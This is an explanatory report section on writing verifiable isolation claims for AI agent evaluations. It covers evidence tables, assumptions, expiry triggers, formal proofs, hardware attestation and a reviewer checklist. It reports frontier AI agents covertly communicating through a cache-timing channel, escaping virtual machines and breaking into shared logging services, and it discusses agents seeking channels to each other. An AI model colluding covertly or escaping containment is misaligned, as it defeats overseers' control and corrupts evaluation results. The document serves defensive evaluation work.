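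## Writing an isolation claim that an outsider can check

The testers of the coding evaluation now have an inventory, a design, test results and logs. Readers of the published score have none of these, and often get only a sentence saying the runs were sandboxed. To judge the score, they need a claim about isolation that is specific enough to be disproved, and the evidence that could disprove it.

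Safety engineers already write arguments of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An isolation claim can be much shorter, but it must also link each statement to its evidence, and it holds only in a given context.

### The parts of a claim

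A complete claim states:

- which runs and which configuration it covers;
- whether it excludes only accidental contact or deliberate contact too;
- which resources the runs shared;
- the evidence for each resource;
- the assumptions behind that evidence;
- the channels that remain open.

The claim should cover runs that crashed and runs the harness repeated, since either could have left something behind. It should also list any other workload that used the same services, as OpenAI's training runs did.

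The kind of contact matters because excluding deliberate contact takes much stronger evidence than excluding accidental contact. Testers have to show that no operation available to an agent would let it communicate with another, even if the two cooperate. They can also split the claim, for example by excluding deliberate contact through stored data but not through timing.

Assumptions and open channels are easy to confuse. An assumption is something the testers believe but haven't shown, such as that no agent can break out of its container, while an open channel is something they know exists. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false too. If two runs use a declared open channel, the claim is still true, but the score may be misleading.

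### A claim for the 2,000-run evaluation

Suppose the testers have replaced the package mirror with a read-only folder, given each run its own git server and removed the log collector. Twenty containers at a time run on each of ten machines. Their claim could read:

> This claim covers the 2,000 scored runs of 2 and 3 November 2026 and 14 crashed runs that the harness repeated. All 2,014 used configuration 7. The attached hashes identify its task images, harness, grader, package folder, network rules and gVisor version, and the attachment also names the model version, its tools and its token limit. No other workload used the ten machines. No run could observe data that another run had stored, changed or deleted, whether by accident or on purpose. The table lists every resource that the runs shared or that could have connected them. The claim does not exclude deliberate contact through timing,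 or effects of one run's load on another's speed. Runs on one machine can affect each other's processor, memory and disk speed, and all runs can affect delays, prompt caching and batching at the model API. We assume that no agent broke out of its container or took control of the harness, that the model provider does not put data from one request into the reply to another, and that the machines ran the configuration that the hashes identify. This evidence does not support a later evaluation if anything in configuration 7, the model or its tools has changed, or if the evaluation takes place after 2 February 2027.

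| Resource | What keeps the runs apart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Container files | A new container for each run, with no writable mounts | Marker tests in both directions; a record of every container's mounts |
| Packages | A folder mounted read-only | Refused writes during the tests; the same hash before and after the evaluation |
| Git server | One for each run, deleted afterwards | Marker tests, including after a reset |
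| Network | A separate network for each run, with no route out | Rules exported from the live machines; one round with 200 scripted runs; firewall logs |
| Grader | A new container for each submission | Reference solutions that got the same scores in every order tried |
| Model API | The harness makes every call, and data storage is off | Account settings; a log of request types |
| Host machines | gVisor, with a fixed share of memory and processor time | Attempts by the evaluated model to reach another run; measurements of slowdown |

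A reader can use each row to ask for specific evidence. If the firewall logs contain a connection between two sandboxes, the testers have to explain it or withdraw the claim. Every marker test should come with the result of its positive control.

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The read-only folder has an argument that covers anything an agent might do from inside its container, and a hash that anyone with a copy can recompute. The model API row depends on settings and a service that the provider controls, and the last row depends on the fact that one model tried to get out and failed. Those two rows are the best place to start for a reader who wants to challenge the claim.

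A reader can't tell from the table alone whether it is complete, so the testers should attach the list of every address and folder that a run could reach, taken from the live configuration. The reader can then look for entries that have no row in the table.

### What a weak claim leaves unproved

By contrast, an isolation claim could be a single sentence, such as "Each run used its own container and was told to work alone." That sentence may be entirely true.

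| Part of the sentence | What it establishes, if true | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| "Each run" | Very little without a list of runs | Whether it covers crashed and repeated runs, and which other workloads used the same services |
| "used its own container" | Separate files and processes, provided the container software worked | Whether the container was new, and whether runs shared folders, packages, a git server, credentials or a grader |
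| "was told to work alone" | The prompt contained an instruction | Whether the agents could make contact, and whether they did |
| No further details | Nothing | Which kind of contact the testers mean, what they tested, what they assumed, which channels stayed open and when the evidence expires |

The part about containers was true at OpenAI before the July incident. OpenAI describes its research environment as providing "isolated, per-run container environments", but by design many of these containers shared one credential for one package repository. In describing the risks its network controls were meant to address, OpenAI mentions unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what models did on the network, but not contact between runs. A reviewer who asked for the evidence behind each shared resource would have found the package repository quickly, without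 knowing anything about its vulnerabilities.

### When the evidence expires

The claim is about runs that have finished, so later changes to the setup can't make it false. They can only stop its evidence from supporting a claim about the next evaluation. How much the testers have to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the old evidence no longer covers | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
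| Task image or mounts | Files and permissions inside the container | Marker tests on files; the record of mounts |
| Network rules or cluster software | Which addresses a run can reach | Export of the live rules; the round with 200 scripted runs |
| A service's software or settings | Which requests change the service | Every listed operation on that service, and a search for unlisted writes |
| Harness or grader | Cleanup, credentials, retries and scoring | Tests after resets and crashes; reference solutions in different orders |
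| Model, tools or token limit | How often agents look for a channel, and what they can break | Attempts by the new model to reach another run |

A new model doesn't change who can write to a folder, so the scripted tests remain valid if nothing else has changed. But the assumption that no agent can break out of its container depends directly on what the model can do. New tools can also add resources to the inventory.

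Evidence can lose its value even if the testers change nothing. If somebody discloses a serious flaw in gVisor in January, the assumption in the November claim becomes less plausible, and the testers should say so. Model providers can also change their caches without telling customers. A claim therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that invalidate it.

The payment-card industry has used both kinds of trigger for years. Its security standard, PCI DSS, lets a company exclude much of its network from an assessment if it separates that part from the systems that handle card data. This separation is called segmentation, and if it fails, the assessors have examined too few systems. Version 4.0.1 therefore requires penetration tests, in which testers try to break through the segmentation, at least every 12 months and after any change to it. The rule, reproduced in WithPCI's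 *11.4.5 If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*, also requires the tests to cover all the segmentation controls in use and confirm that they isolate the card systems from everything outside the assessment.

Service providers have to test twice as often, every six months, and also after any change, according to an answer from the standard's publisher, PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. A separate rule, which WithPCI also reproduces, applies to providers that host several customers on shared systems. They must confirm every six months, by penetration testing, that the controls separating one customer from another work. This was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and is now a requirement. This rule is the closest parallel to isolation between runs, because the customers, like the runs,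 are equals on the same infrastructure and should not be able to reach each other.

Six months between tests is too long for most evaluations, whose images and services may change every week, so changes have to trigger most retests. This trigger has to be automatic. Before starting, the harness can compare the hashes of the current configuration with those of the tested one, and stop if they differ. For the coding evaluation, a reasonable schedule would be to run the round with 200 scripted runs before every evaluation, and the full set of marker tests after a change and at least every three months.

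The precedent is also imperfect because a card-data customer wants to keep the neighbours out, whereas two agents may both want to make contact. A test in which one side tries to break in while the other does nothing can miss a channel that requires cooperation, so testers of agents should script both sides.

### What a proof about the machine can add

Tests cover the operations that someone tried. A mathematical proof can cover every sequence of actions $w$, which is what the definition of isolation requires. Rushby's 1982 technique does this by examining one operation at a time. Let $\Phi_B(s)$ be the part of the machine's state $s$ that belongs to B. If A performs an operation that changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, the proof must show that

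$$\Phi_B(s')=\Phi_B(s).$$

It must also show that the effect of B's own operations on B's part depends only on that part. Four further conditions cover input, output and the choice of the next operation. If every operation meets the conditions, no sequence of operations, however long, can carry information from A to B. The result applies to the real machine only if the mathematical description of the machine is accurate.

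*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) narrowed that gap for a small operating-system kernel. The paper presents a machine-checked proof that seL4, when configured correctly, enforces a form of noninterference. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code rather than to a simplified design. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and it excludes timing channels.

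In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described letting its strongest models attack its own defences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents found a way to communicate by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, and they also escaped from some of the virtual machines. OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and extended its monitoring to spot models that try to collaborate. Monitoring can catch agents using a timing channel, but it doesn't close the channel, so the November claim rules out deliberate contact only through stored data.

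Even a perfect kernel proof would not rule out communication from A to B through the package mirror. A kernel enforces a policy about who may communicate with whom, and the testers' policy has to let A send requests to the mirror and the mirror send replies to B. The proof guarantees that A cannot reach B by any other route, but the kernel is working correctly when it carries these requests and replies. If the mirror is on a different machine, the proof doesn't cover it at all.

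The testers also couldn't fix this by proving something about the mirror, because the required property is false for a live mirror: $\Phi_B(s')\neq\Phi_B(s)$ whenever A is the first to install a package. They would have to replace the mirror with something that has the property, such as the read-only folder, and the argument would then be so short that a formal proof would add little.

Rushby's related paper *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) proposes cutting the permitted channels between two components and checking that the components are then completely isolated, which shows that there are no other channels. Testers can use this idea without proving anything. In the coding evaluation, they could cut the model API channel by replacing the API with recorded replies during a test. If two scripted runs can still affect each other, there is a channel the testers haven't declared.

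Most evaluations run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof. Moving an ordinary coding evaluation to seL4 would take a lot of work, and it would strengthen a boundary that OpenAI's agents didn't need to cross to exchange messages. The move might be worthwhile for cyber evaluations of very capable models, once the shared services have been removed.

### Attestation of what ran

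The November claim also assumes that the machines ran the configuration in the attached list. An outsider normally has to take the testers' word for this. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) makes the same complaint about published safety cases, arguing that even when the inspection tools are open source, outsiders can't confirm which system the developer tested or that the transcript is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems that have reproducible builds, where anyone can rebuild a component and check its hash against the published one.

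Hardware can supply part of the missing evidence. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts from a published image, and a secure chip signs a measurement of that image with a key that nobody can extract.
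2. The auditor and the model's developer check the signature, then send in the test code, test data and model in encrypted form.
3. The environment computes hashes of all three, runs the test and produces a result.
4. It publishes a signed statement that ties the result to those hashes in a public log.

A reader can then verify that this code tested this model and gave this result, without seeing the model or the test data. The reader has to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from different makers, although a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the data.

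The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor, so it was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the unprotected version relative to the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about 5 times with graphics processors that support this protection, but they haven't built such a version.

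The design also gives each user session a new protected environment with cleared memory and no permanent storage, partly to prevent hidden channels between sessions. An agent evaluation would need the same isolation for each run and for each service the run uses. The three benchmarks needed no package mirror or git server, so the prototype is weak evidence about how well this would work for 200 agents at once.

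Attestation shows which configuration ran, but not whether that configuration isolates the runs. If 200 attested containers all use the same attested live mirror, their signatures will be valid even though the runs are connected. Valid signatures also don't rule out that the testers ran other evaluations and didn't report them. Testers can reduce this doubt by publishing the hashes and a list of run numbers before they start, then accounting for every number afterwards. This takes almost no effort and makes it much harder to change the account later, even without special hardware.

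### What outsiders can ask for at the end of 2026

Developers have begun to accept that they should write such arguments down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

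The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two guidelines that bear directly on isolation between runs: developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and they should attack every service a model could reach during training, such as an internet cache. The second guideline comes close to requiring an inventory of those services. But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, and it isn't clear that they would apply to an evaluation like ExploitGym.

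The reviewers are also insiders. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would examine each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and technical staff to the reviewers, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it. Testers could well apply that second rule to isolation. A note that never reached another run does not breach the November claim, but it shows that an agent was looking for a channel.

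OpenAI's tests have since explicitly targeted contact between agents. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape, or communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) had already reported the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services.

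OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Those vulnerabilities gave limited internet access, so they were failures of containment, but a logging service that an agent can break into could also carry information between runs. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these failures, but a reader can't tell from them whether the runs behind a particular score were isolated.

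Outside evaluators could check an isolation claim if they had the right access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could export the network rules or run a marker test on the live environment, which nobody can do from a published document. These checks would be much more useful if the evaluator chose the environment and the time. METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike carried out their reviews at OpenAI after the July incident had already caused damage.

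Government testers have mostly looked at problems other than isolation between evaluation runs. Neither the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, nor UK AISI appears to have published a standard for such isolation by December 2026. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, and the examples in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concern biological misuse and product security. The examples still show the value of an outside team. The US testers found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, at first thought them useless, and then combined them into an attack that worked about half the time.

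OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Outsiders can quote it back to the company, but a general framework can't replace evidence about a particular evaluation. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Setting a required format for isolation claims would be a modest and useful early task for that body.

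Publishing more numbers won't help if outsiders can't check them. In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It also published its own models' figures on the measure it favours for setting such thresholds, but third parties cannot verify them because they come from internal code. A statement that 3,000 isolation tests found nothing would have the same weakness if the testers did not share their scripts, controls and configuration.

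### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with little time should start with the question about reachable addresses and folders, because one service missing from the answer can invalidate the rest of the claim.

- Does the claim account for every run the harness started, and for other workloads that used the same services?
- Do the hashes of the tested configuration match those of the configuration that ran?
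- Does the claim exclude deliberate contact, and if so, through timing as well as stored data?
- Does the inventory include every address and folder that a run could reach under the live configuration?
- For each shared resource, what stops one run from changing it or another from observing the change?
- Did each clean test also detect a channel that the testers had opened on purpose?
- Do the service logs record reads as well as writes, and has someone searched them for contact?
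- Which assumptions depend on the model failing to break something, and how hard did the testers let it try?
- What has changed since the tests, including newly disclosed flaws?
- Can someone outside the team repeat at least one of the tests?
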